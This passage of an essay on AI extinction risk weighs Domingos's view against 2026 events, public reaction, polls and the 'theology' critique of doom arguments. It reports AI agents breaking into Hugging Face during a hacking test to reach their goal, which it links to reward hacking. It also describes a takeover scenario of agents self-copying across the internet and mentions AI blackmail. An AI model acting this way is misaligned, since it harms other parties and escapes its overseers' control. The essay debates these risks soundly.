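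To people who were already worried, this looked like an early, minor case of what they had been predicting. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it because it helped them reach a goal they did have, and a stupider system couldn't have done it. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) describes Christiano's takeover scenario as the same incident "on steroids". In that scenario, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself out and spreads across the internet.

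The incident also fits Domingos's view fairly well. He had warned in 2018 that AIs would take instructions too literally, and agents that hacked during a hacking test are an extreme case of that. People had built the barriers that failed to contain them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, thinks we are nowhere near an agent that breaks into other computers to copy itself and survive, and points out that people can turn rogue agents off once they find them. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic run so many agents that they may not know what their systems are doing. This matters for Domingos's argument because people can't check systems whose actions they don't see.

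The agents were skilled at achieving their goals but had terrible judgement about what they were allowed to do to achieve them. Domingos's contrast between AI that is too intelligent and AI that is too stupid assumes that skill and judgement go together, and his remedy for stupid AI was to make it smarter. A smarter agent might have understood that its makers didn't want it to attack another company and held back, or it might have understood this, attacked anyway and left fewer traces. The break-in doesn't show which would have happened, but Domingos's sentence in Expresso would now need a long qualification.

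### Does familiarity make doom seem far-fetched?

Domingos claimed that doom scenarios seem less plausible as people get used to AI. If so, the public should have been getting calmer by the autumn of 2026, when far more people had used AI than in 2023. But Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe us out before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the company, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators.

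Few people know AI better than Coxon and Hubinger, but they may have been worried before they knew it well, since Anthropic attracts worried people. Someone whose view changed is better evidence. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his fellow mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal that summer and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared AI could kill everyone. Gowers had always worried more about climate change. He still didn't know how worried to be about AI, but he joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute and decided he ought to think about the question properly. Domingos probably meant a different kind of familiarity with AI, but mathematicians had just seen it become very good at their own job.

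Many well-informed people were not persuaded. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, another veteran of the field, said the doomers were mistaken. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, defended Coxon against personal attacks but dismissed extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy that distracted from real harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), who knows the technology well and distrusts the companies, still finds Domingos's word "far-fetched" about right.

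Polls offer little support for Domingos's claim, though they don't refute it. AP-NORC (2026) found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, but people can think this without expecting AI to kill them. Axios notes that Americans were growing unhappy with AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction came up. The September panic began when millions of people learned what researchers believed, not when they noticed something about their own chatbots. A proper test would ask the same people about extinction several times as they used AI more, and compare them with people who didn't use it. Until someone does that, the claim is a guess about public opinion, and it looks like a poor guess given the events of 2026.

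### Theology or science?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a serious version of the joke that AI doom is a religion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the book's method "more theology than science". They mean that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain their ideas in parables and arrive at an end of the world, without making a prediction that anyone could check beforehand. Belief in a flat Earth is also wrong, they write, but it starts from observations.

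Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that its makers can't predict, and that friendly behaviour today tells us little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that the bad behaviour the book cites, such as blackmail and antisemitism, is all too human rather than alien.

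They also attack the book's comparison of AI training with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who like ice cream. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They also deny that engineers will get only one try. They expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People can find and fix problems during that period, as they did with cars and planes.

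On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, one reader objected that some arguments about AI have to be logical, because there is good reason to expect that the dangerous behaviour won't show up until systems are very capable, and critics dismiss experiments as artificial when researchers do provoke it early in a laboratory. Another thought the difference from evolution was exaggerated, because although training adjusts every connection, it follows a simple scoring rule that people choose partly by trial and error, which gives them much less fine control than it seems. A third said that alien preferences were irrelevant, since a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

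The cookie example is weaker than it looks, because we have long experience of coworkers and none of superintelligence. The demand for predictions is fair, however, and the replies don't really meet it. If friendly behaviour doesn't count against Yudkowsky's theory, unfriendly behaviour shouldn't count for it as strongly as its supporters would like. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, fits the theory, but it also fits ordinary reward hacking, which researchers knew about in 1998 and which Barnett and colleagues had named as one of the plausible risks.

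The same complaint applies to numerical estimates of the risk. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger's 10% because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". But this objection applies equally to low estimates, including the very low one implied by Domingos's bolt of lightning.

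A theory also doesn't have to be fully testable before people prepare for the possibility that it is true. Erdil had compared the doomers' methods to theology, but in November 2026 he still thought an intelligence explosion was likely enough that civilization needed a plan.
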